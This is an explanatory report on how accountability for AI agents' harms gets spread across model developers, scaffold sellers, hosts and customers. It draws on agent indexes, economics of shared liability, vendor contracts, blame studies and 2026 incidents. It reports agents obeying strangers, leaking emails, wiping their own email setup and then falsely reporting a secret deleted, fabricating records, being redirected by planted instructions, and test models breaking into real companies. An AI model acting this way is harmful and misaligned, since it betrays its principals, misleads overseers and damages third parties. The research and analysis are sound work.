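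Burgess accepts that tracing responsibility will more often end in a compromise between several parties than in a single culprit, and that evidence of negligent policies could change the outcome. He also suggests holding agents themselves responsible where tracing becomes impractical, but an agent would have no money to compensate the clinics. His argument is conceptual, and he does not test it against a particular case.

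### What developers of deployed agents disclose

How well a deployer can judge an agent depends partly on what the companies behind it publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They were chosen from 95 candidates because they could pursue a loosely specified goal with limited supervision and use tools to change things outside the conversation. They also had to be public, general-purpose, usable without programming skill, and either widely searched for or made by a large or prominent company. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks.

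Seven of the researchers recorded 45 items of information about each agent, 1,350 in all, from public sources such as documentation, websites and demonstrations. Another researcher reviewed every entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments. The team ran no experiments on the agents.

Nearly all 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from the leading AI companies and Chinese developers, the sellers of these agents do not train the models inside them, and nine agents let the customer choose between models from different providers. When one developer changes its model, it can therefore alter the behaviour of many products whose makers had no part in the change.

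Companies differ in how much of the chain they control. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the scaffold and can see how people use the agent. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, runs the platform for its Breeze agents but relies on OpenAI's models, and its customers configure the agents by filling in templates. Breeze asks for human approval by default, though agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built this way as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can fully control or see into the other's part. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, while the customer cannot inspect the model. All of these companies have at most limited control over what happens in outside tools.

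The companies published little that would help a customer fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight pieces of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was highest for business platforms, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat applications. For 25 agents they found no results of internal safety tests. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a system. The dental-software firm would learn little from a card for the model alone about what the model does with a key to the firm's databases. Staufer and colleagues warn that such documents may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

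What customers can see during a run also varies. Ten agents show detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use, and twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only warn customers that they have reached a limit. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously do not.

Tool providers and websites see even less. Seven of the agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let sites recognise them, while six present themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from. A host that wanted to treat agents' delete commands with extra caution often could not tell which commands came from agents.

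An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information. A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or shared them with customers under contract. The Index leaves out products that only write code, so it would include the dental-software firm's assistant only if the assistant could do other work too. For the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about safety. The two editions used different selection criteria, so their figures do not show a trend.

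Staufer and colleagues conclude that this layered structure diffuses accountability so that no single organisation is clearly responsible. Their data support the premise that different firms build the layers and disclose little about them. But they did not study any harm or dispute, so they could not observe whether the structure let anyone escape responsibility.

### Agents that hand work to other agents

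Control and knowledge are divided further when one agent delegates parts of a task to others. The agent that delegates, called the orchestrator, holds the authority granted by the principal, but it may receive only a result from each sub-agent, with little of the reasoning behind it. Each sub-agent works from its instructions, which may leave out most of the context.

Suppose the coding assistant had used two sub-agents for the tidy-up, one to list the databases and label the unused ones, and another to delete every database with that label. The first labels the live database as unused because its name is uninformative. The second receives a list that doesn't show which labels are guesses, and deletes the database as instructed. The orchestrating agent then reports that the test system is tidy. An investigator would have to look at three agents' records as well as five parties' decisions.

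*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the federal industry department, describes a similar failure in a hypothetical travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Neither agent misreported anything, but the handover's designers had allowed free text. A form with required fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

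Other agents in the chain often fail to catch such errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a system with separate planning, executing and reviewing agents, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. They also cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A second agent that checks the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second person with independent judgment, especially when so many products use the same few models.

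Agents can also mislead one another through shared files rather than messages. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and later agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. One agent made the false claim, another created the false evidence, and the experiment's organisers provided a shared store that did not distinguish real records from invented ones.

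New parties can join the chain while an agent is running. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may add a channel or follow an address that someone else supplies, and so reach services nobody assessed beforehand. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this by planting instructions that made an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages through it from a program the attacker controlled. When a tool enters the chain this way, the deployer has had no chance to check its provider or agree on who is responsible for what.

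### Four governance practices under stress

Reid and colleagues examine how well four practices organisations use to govern agents work as more agents and organisations become involved. The easiest setting is a single organisation that governs every agent. The next is a group of organisations that deploy agents under shared rules, as in an online marketplace. The hardest is the open internet, where no common authority exists.

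| Practice | Aim | Strain within one organisation | Added strain between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Establish which agents and principals caused an outcome | The evidence is spread over several agents' records | Each organisation holds its own logs, which do not join up unless the parties have built a shared system |
| Authorisation | Ensure that each agent acts on a principal's mandate | An agent that lacks a permission asks another that has it, and the second complies | An agent commits its organisation to a deal that the organisation cannot reverse alone |
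| Oversight | Let the people responsible follow what agents do and intervene | Agents act faster than reviewers can read | Each organisation can watch its own agents but not the wider pattern |
| Evaluation | Establish that the system is fit for its purpose | Agents that pass tests separately can fail together | No organisation can freely test its agents with everyone else's |

Attribution can fail because the record is incomplete, or because a complete record still leaves investigators unsure which step was decisive. Better records help in both cases. Reid and colleagues also describe outcomes with no decisive step, which emerge from many actions that were each reasonable. Investigators can attribute those outcomes only to the participating agents together, which is close to the collective response that Thompson rejected for officials.

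The authorisation problem is known as the confused deputy. Suppose the programmer's agent had no permission to delete databases but could send requests to a maintenance agent that did. If the maintenance agent treated every request from a colleague's agent as approved, the deletion would go ahead. Each person involved could still point to a rule they had followed, because the programmer's agent had no power to delete and the maintenance agent acted on a request from inside the firm. Proposals to limit delegated authority address this, usually by narrowing permissions at each step.

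Reid and colleagues use a hypothetical purchase to show what changes when a transaction crosses organisations. A buyer authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, notices during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. If the seller were another department, a manager could cancel the order. Because the seller is a separate company, the buyer must use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer mistyped the limit, whoever set up the agent let it check its authority only once, and the marketplace did not require a final confirmation.

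Oversight weakens even when a person is formally in charge. People who approve many requests start to trust them and eventually approve by reflex, and they may lose the skills to judge the work. If the owner of the dental-software firm had kept approvals on while the agent sent hundreds of requests a day, she might have approved the deletion too, and the log would have recorded her as the person who authorised it.

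An organisation may also misjudge which setting it is in. If a clinic's receptionist starts using a browser agent to change appointments, the dental-software firm is dealing, perhaps unknowingly, with an agent it does not govern. So far, agents seldom work together across companies. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time and passed the whole context along with the task. Coding assistants were the main exception because they already create sub-agents to work in parallel. The strains between organisations are therefore still largely predicted, while those within one firm already matter to people who use coding agents.

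Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, is more pessimistic about the evidence that delegation leaves behind. He lists six kinds of evidence that an inquiry needs, including the context and logic of a decision and any human override, and judges how far four types of system can supply them. By his scoring, systems that follow fixed rules supply five of the six by design, while agentic systems supply none in full. He devised the scheme and scored the systems himself, without collecting data from working systems. He also distinguishes a log that lets an investigator replay a decision from one that shows whether the decision was sound. A record of the deletion could include every command and the model's version without showing whether anyone had given the agent what it needed to recognise a live database.

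### Whom agents obey

A delegation chain relies on the assumption that an agent acts on its principal's instructions and not on a stranger's. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in a live laboratory setting in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal assistants. Each ran on its own isolated virtual machine with persistent memory, an email account, access to a chat server and broad power to run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail.

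Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. The company that supplied the model was the provider, and everyone else was a non-owner. The agents complied with most requests from non-owners that did not look obviously harmful, even when the request did not benefit the owner. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

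In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still on the email provider's server. An owner who relied on the agent's report would have wrongly believed the secret was gone.

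The agents complied with some requests but refused to forge a sender's address, tamper with stored emails or accept a stranger's claim to be their owner. When two agents with the same owner and model received the same request to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The owner could not have predicted this difference from the model or his own role.

Shapira and colleagues attribute much of this to the lack of what they call a stakeholder model, a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, who else is affected and what it owes to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully. The scaffold's instructions named the owner, but the model could not verify who was speaking, and it received instructions and other text in the same stream. The person whose words led to the harm may therefore be outside the delegation chain.

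Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the email disclosures lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards. They do not answer, and conclude that the behaviour raises unresolved questions about accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for the resulting harm.

The researchers were trying to break the agents, so they looked for single examples of failure and did not estimate failure rates. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had far more power over their machines than a cautious deployer would allow. The study cannot show how often ordinary users would meet these failures, or whether a commercial product with stricter permission checks would have them.

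The study also cannot show that responsibility is impossible to assign. The researchers knew who had sent each request and published the conversations, so tracing events was easier than it would be between companies that keep separate logs. The study left open how to divide responsibility among the requester, the owner, the scaffold's makers and the model's provider, and nobody had to settle that question. No customer claimed compensation, and no company had to defend its part in what happened.

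## Why each party takes less care when responsibility is shared

None of the five parties in the database case prevented the deletion, partly because knowledge was divided among them. Even a party that knows about a risk may do little to reduce it if it expects others to prevent the harm or pay for it.

### A worthwhile control that nobody buys

Suppose the deletion causes a loss of $1,000,000, and four companies must split any such loss equally: the AI company, the seller of the coding assistant, the hosting company and the dental-software firm. (The programmer is the firm's employee and pays nothing.) For $60,000, the host could add a confirmation step that lowers the probability of the loss from 0.11 to 0.01. The step would save 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 on average, so it is worth buying. But the host bears only a quarter of the loss, so it would spend $60,000 to save itself $25,000,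 and it leaves the step out. The same calculation applies if one of the other three companies is the one that could add the step, so none of them would add it either.

Changing how the companies split the loss can persuade at most one of them to buy a $60,000 control. A company that bears a share *s* of the loss saves *s* × $100,000 by buying the control, so it does so only if its share is above 60 per cent, and two companies cannot both have a share that large. If the probability had started at 0.21, and the seller of the coding assistant also had a $60,000 control that removed a separate 0.10, no fixed division of the loss would persuade both companies to act.

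The economist Bengt Holmström proved the general result. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each one works. Economists call it free riding when one member saves effort at the others' expense. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Only the team's total result *x* is visible, so a member's pay can depend only on *x*, and the payments must add up to *x*. Two conditions then conflict:

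- Effort is efficient when each member works until the cost of a little more effort equals what that effort adds to the team's result.
- A self-interested member works until the cost of a little more effort equals what it adds to that member's own pay.

Both conditions hold only if each member's pay rises by a full dollar whenever the result rises by a dollar. This is impossible with two or more members, because an extra dollar of result adds only one dollar to the money available to pay them.

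This argument covers only rules under which pay varies smoothly with the result, but Border also proves the same for all other rules. When the result falls slightly, nobody can tell who slacked, so to deter everyone the rule must cut each member's pay by at least what that member could have gained by slacking. In a team of four, those cuts would have to total about four times the fall in the result, but the rule can only divide the fall itself among the members. The same is true when several companies share a loss.

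One solution is to stop requiring the payments to add up to the total gain or loss. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus if the result reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Holmstrom concluded that this gives an outside party a new role, running the scheme. In the deletion case, each of the four companies would pay the full $1,000,000, and the host would again save $100,000 by adding its confirmation step. No court would need to work out which company had skipped which step. But someone outside the chain would have to collect $3,000,000 more than the clinics lost, and a twelve-person firm could not pay its part. Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) also found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when the members are risk averse, meaning that they would pay to avoid uncertainty.

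The other solution is to find out who skipped a worthwhile control and make that company bear the whole loss. If the host leaves out the confirmation step, it faces an expected cost of 0.11 × $1,000,000 = $110,000. If it adds the step for $60,000, it has taken proper care and owes nothing more. The host will therefore add the step, provided a court can tell who skipped it. If courts could trace the omission only half the time, and nobody paid in the other half, the expected cost of skipping the step would fall to $55,000. That is less than the $60,000 cost of adding it, so the host would skip it.

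| Rule | Expected cost to the host without the step | Expected cost with the step | Does the host add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies split every loss equally | $27,500 | $62,500 | No |
| Whoever skipped a worthwhile control pays everything, and courts can always tell | $110,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| The same rule, but courts can tell only half the time | $55,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Each company pays the full loss | $110,000 | $70,000 | Yes |

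The problem returns when controls overlap. In the database case, either an approval prompt in the coding assistant or a confirmation step at the host would probably have caught the mistake. Suppose each control would cost $60,000 and either alone would be enough. If neither company adds its control and a court divides the loss between them, each expects to pay $55,000, so neither has a financial reason to add one. A rule that punishes omissions therefore works better if someone has decided beforehand which company is responsible for the control. Li and Schnedler (2024) study a related remedy in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, where declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem.

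The four companies could also bargain. If each put $15,000 towards the confirmation step, each would save $25,000. But they would have to know about the control and about one another, and be able to check that the host had built it. Some of them do not have a contract with each other. Holmstrom's assumption that only the joint result is visible is too pessimistic for agents, because a disabled approval setting or an account-wide key usually leaves some record, though people outside the company may not be able to obtain it.

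### Who answers for the agent in vendors' contracts

Real chains rarely split losses equally, because suppliers write contracts that pass most of the loss to the customer. *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (Clifford Chance, 2026) describes the usual terms. Unless the customer negotiates hard, the supplier provides the software "as is" and disclaims responsibility for its accuracy and fitness for purpose. Many contracts add that the customer should not rely on the outputs, which for an agent include its actions. If the agent wrongly authorises a payment, the customer ultimately bears the risk.

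Anthropic's terms for business customers follow this pattern. Under the *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is "responsible for all activity under its account" and must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using them. Anthropic takes no responsibility for features that third parties offer through its services. The terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue and data. For services labeled as beta, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower that limit to $1,000 if the fees were higher. Anthropic promises to defend customers against third-party claims only when they concern intellectual property.

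The requirement to evaluate outputs before using them is hard to meet when the output is itself an action. An owner who turns off approvals has in effect accepted responsibility for a review that nobody carries out.

OpenAI used similar wording in a version of its *Business Terms* that covered its programming interface and ChatGPT Enterprise. The customer was "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking them, with human review as appropriate. Liability was again limited to a year's payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The customer also had to compensate OpenAI for claims by others about applications it had built on the service. A scaffold builder would therefore have to cover claims that its own customers brought against the model developer over its product. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the May 2026 version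 also disclaims responsibility for third-party services.

Meta went further in the Commercial Terms it announced for autumn 2026, which cover businesses that advertise, keep pages or run WhatsApp accounts on its platforms. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, businesses are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" associated with the AI features. Separate terms require them to compensate Meta for claims arising from their use of its Business Agents, which answer customers' questions. If such an agent misstates a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop may have to answer the customer's claim and pay for Meta's defence. A business that disagrees with the terms has to stop using Meta's products commercially. Meta postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November after objections to its plans to crawl business websites, according to Engadget's *Meta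 is delaying its controversial new business terms amid scraping concerns*.

Companies also hold customers responsible for what agents do on their services. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes terms under which JPMorgan Chase holds users responsible for an agent even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". The web-hosting company Vercel, in its *Updates to legal terms*, counts third-party tools in its marketplace among a customer's authorised users, so the customer is bound by what those tools do. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes contractual duties of loyalty and care for AI products, reviewed four consumer products, including Claude and ChatGPT, and found that the terms implicitly left the risk with the user. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

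These contracts change the calculation in the database case. Suppose the dental-software firm pays the host $2,400 a year and the host's terms limit its liability to that amount. The confirmation step would still save $100,000 in expectation, but the host would save only 0.10 × $2,400 = $240. The dental-software firm has a strong reason to buy any control it can, but it cannot install a confirmation step in someone else's system. Such a contract concentrates responsibility on one party and leaves everyone else with the same weak incentive as the members of Holmstrom's team.

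However, the host builds the step once for all its customers. If 250 of them faced the same risk, a saving of $240 on each would cover the $60,000. Suppliers also lose business when their products destroy data, and a large customer can negotiate better terms. So a liability limit leaves a vendor with some reason to take care, but less than the harm warrants, especially for controls that cost something for every customer, such as staff who answer the phone when an agent is about to delete a database.

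Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that companies may choose to distribute responsibility this way partly because it makes responsibility hard to pin down. Algorithmic systems increasingly come from chains of companies that pass data to one another, and each company can see only a few steps along its chain, a limit which Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A company with enough market power can design its position in the chain. It can keep control of a model and offer it as a service, under terms that leave the customer answerable for the results, and it can place parts of the operation in countries whose rules suit it.

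The contracts are consistent with this, but they don't prove intent. Software companies disclaimed liability long before they sold agents, as Nissenbaum complained in 1996, and a vendor that cannot foresee how customers will use a general-purpose product has an ordinary reason to promise less. A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard motive is to establish. OpenAI launched a service called ChatGPT Business Hub with terms that, according to lawyers, could have made businesses give up unrelated claims against it. One of the lawyers, Gary Kibel of Davis+Gilbert, called the wording "incredibly intentional", while OpenAI said that it had not intended the terms to cover such claims. OpenAI rewrote the terms within hours of a journalist's first enquiry, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. The revised terms still release OpenAI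 from claims arising from a business's own agent.

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The clinics never accepted the AI company's terms, so liability law determines whether they can claim against it directly. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, contrasts a "solely responsible" clause with a Senate bill that would expose both the builders and the operators of agents to liability for hacking.

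### When someone else might act

People can also neglect a precaution without calculating what it would save them. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students sitting alone in separate rooms talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. One of the voices was a recording, and it began to sound as if the speaker was having a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the recording ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. The groups were small, with 13 students each in the first and last.

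Those rates are for each person, but the victim needs only one person to act. If five listeners each had a 31 per cent chance of responding, independently of one another, the chance that at least one responded would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. For two listeners at 62 per cent, it would be about 86 per cent. On this calculation, the extra listeners left the victim's chance of getting help about the same. A firm would be making a similar mistake if it assumed that having five parties who could each catch an agent's mistake made it five times safer.

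The analogy with companies is loose, because the students had seconds to decide and no assigned duties, while a hosting company can spend months designing its delete command. But people inside companies make the decisions, and they too may assume that someone else has dealt with a problem. Bickman (1971), in *The effect of another bystander's ability to help on bystander intervention in an emergency*, found that the effect disappears when the witness believes that the other person cannot help. By the same reasoning, the hosting company might have behaved differently if the coding assistant's requests had carried a notice that the owner had switched approvals off.

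### Delegation to a machine

The bystander experiment concerns failing to help, but delegation may also make people more willing to ask for something wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Many of the studies used a game in which people roll a die, report the number and receive more money for higher numbers, so they can gain by lying. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them by writing exact rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

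In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported for themselves. About 75 per cent were honest when they gave a machine exact rules for reporting, and only 12 to 16 per cent were when they set it a goal. People who set a goal could ask for profit without having to tell the machine to lie. The pattern was the same whether people chose to delegate or had to.

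They also tested large language models by giving them the instructions. When participants asked for outright cheating, the models were far more likely than human agents to comply. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. So a human employee may refuse a bad request that a model would often carry out.

The studies measured cheating for small sums by people acting alone, so they are better evidence about vague instructions than about chains of companies. An executive who tells an agent to "increase collections this month" can benefit from threatening letters that she would never have dictated. In most real uses of agents, though, nobody wants the harm. The dental firm's programmer had nothing to gain from the deletion, and the request to tidy up was vague for innocent reasons.

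Agents may do less when others are present, but the evidence is mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of language models play a repeated game in which each player could pay into a common pool that benefited everyone, or keep its money and still benefit from what the others paid in. Players could choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward contributors and punish free riders. Reasoning models, such as those in OpenAI's o1 series, had serious difficulty cooperating. Some conventional models kept contributions high throughout, while others drifted or followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Free riding therefore depended on the model and was not a general effect of putting models in groups. The models were also older than the ones companies now deploy, and the game rewarded selfishness, which coding tasks usually do not.

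Reid and colleagues cite a study in which later agents corrected few of the first agent's errors. This resembles a bystander effect, but the explanation may simply be that the later agents didn't recognise the errors. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would need to show the same agent the same error, once as the only reviewer and once with other reviewers present, and compare how often it objects.

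### How onlookers divide the blame

Expected blame affects how careful people are, so it matters how outsiders assign it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants recruited online. Participants read a short story in which a person used an AI system, the system hacked bank accounts, and people lost money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the loss and how much blame it deserved. The versions of the story differed in how much the person had decided. Between 52 and 56 people judged each of the first three versions below, and 80 judged the last.

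| What the story said | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second row, but the AI was a language model directing a separate tool | 25 | Model 69, tool 78 | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 |

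Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the wrongful means, but they gave a person a higher causal rating than an AI for the same choice. When a person told an AI to make money and the AI chose hacking, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants rated the person's at about 92 and the AI's below 30.

The last row is the most relevant to chains. The user did the same thing as in the second row, but the user's rating for causing the loss fell from 51 to 25 when the AI was described as two components. Participants were not told to divide a fixed amount of blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across whatever components the story mentions, which leaves less for the human. The two versions were tested in separate studies with different participants, so some of the drop could reflect differences between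 the groups.

Another study added the AI's developer, a company that had failed to run security tests that could have predicted the hacking. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause as the AI that did the hacking. The user's ratings fell significantly, even though this version, unlike the earlier one, said the user had left the system unsupervised. The AI's ratings hardly changed, so adding the developer mainly reduced the blame on the user.

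A user who gives an agent a harmless task and walks away can expect observers to be lenient, especially if they hear about every company and component involved. A developer that skips safety tests can expect harsher judgment. But Carro and Lagnado did not test whether these judgments change how much care anyone takes. They also measured opinions about a fictional hacking spree in which each party's conduct was described, whereas people who read about a real accident may hear only about the user.

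### The moral crumple zone

The human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system can receive more blame than their control over the event justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless stressed the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice flying by hand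 at high altitude had to take over in a confusing situation. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made errors, but argues that the design of the system had left them with responsibility and only limited control, and that public accounts of such accidents tend to overlook this.

Carro and Lagnado's participants, by contrast, blamed the AI more than the user whenever the AI had chosen the means. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier experiments that found both patterns, depending on the setting. The results may differ because of what people believe the human could control. Operators and pilots have a formal duty to supervise, whereas the user in the story had only made a request. When participants read that the user had specified the hacking, they blamed the user far more than the AI.

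Contracts can make a party formally responsible for a decision without giving it matching control. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), Anthropic's acceptable use policy requires human oversight, from 12 November 2026, when its models contribute to high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing. Under the *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer that breaks the usage policy must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims arising from the breach. Oversight is a sensible requirement if the reviewer has the time and information to refuse a bad proposal, but a reviewer who has neither is still the person who approved the decision when it goes wrong.

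Blaming the clerk also does little to prevent the next accident. In the database case, the programmer could have watched the run, and blame might make the next programmer more attentive. But the programmer could not have narrowed the permissions on the host's keys or added a confirmation step to the host's delete command. If the inquiry stops at the programmer, the host's expected saving from adding that step is still $240.

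## How blame was assigned in incidents of 2025 and 2026

The database case is hypothetical, but in 2025 and 2026 agents deleted real databases and broke into companies' systems, and the parties had to explain themselves in public. The same questions apply to each incident: which parties were in the chain, what each controlled, what each said about the others, who discovered the harm and when, and who bore the losses.

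### Four AI companies and one contractor

Irregular is an Israeli company that builds simulated computer networks, which AI companies use to measure how well their models can hack before releasing them. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the open internet during Irregular's tests and entered the systems of real organisations that were not involved in the tests.

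Irregular invented the fictional companies, built the networks and set up their connection to the internet. The AI companies supplied the models. As Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models ran without the safeguards used in the public versions, and Anthropic's prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, although they did have access. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, a Claude model that had trouble reaching the simulated target attacked the real company instead.

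On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and within a day it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest dating from April. It told the organisations and its contractor, Irregular, on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected an intruder. Irregular's monitoring had not caught the problem either, and Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's incident had prompted it to look.

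| AI company | How it learned of its incident | When it spoke publicly | What it said about Irregular | What it said about its own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, 24 July | 30 July | The two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access | It could have checked the connections and watched the logs |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | Irregular had misconfigured the test | It was investigating |
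| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | By 7 August | The two companies had misunderstood each other | It would review how it sets limits for outside tests |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Irregular had since changed its testing | Its model had acted appropriately |

Meta blamed the contractor most plainly. In a statement to CNN, its spokesperson cited "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta also promised a full retrospective, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) instead asked about things Meta controlled, including how it authorises weaker safeguards for a test. Calcalist noted that OpenAI, unlike Meta, did not blame Irregular.

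Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise about repairs, not an admission of sole fault, since Anthropic also listed steps that both companies could have taken. Either could have tested every route to the internet before the exercise began, or read the logs while it ran. Each party has little reason to add overlapping controls like these when it expects the other to have them.

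Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google argued that the break-ins did not need to be disclosed because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak, because a company that offers a bounty has invited the testers. Google also said its model stopped each time it recognised a real company, but by then the model had guessed passwords or used leaked credentials to get in. Google did inform the three businesses and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

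### Irregular's own account

Irregular published its explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It attributed the matching name to "human oversight" and said that internet access had been available unintentionally. It also pointed out that the models had received the internal addresses of the simulated target and had gone after the real website "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic had conceded that its prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

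Irregular described all the disclosures as one issue from a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three break-ins happened in a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*). He also noticed that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: it was an oversight, the real site was little known, and a new site can appear after a test is designed. Irregular did not say which applied, and gave no dates or count of incidents.

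Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented publicly by then, although Irregular had told it about the break-ins in July. Irregular may have been honouring its contracts by protecting its customers' confidentiality, but readers in August could not have known that a fourth company was involved.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. Irregular had earlier said that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If its customers set those deadlines, they share responsibility for the pressure. An unnamed source in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards,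 so the two sides had different expectations of how the tests would run.

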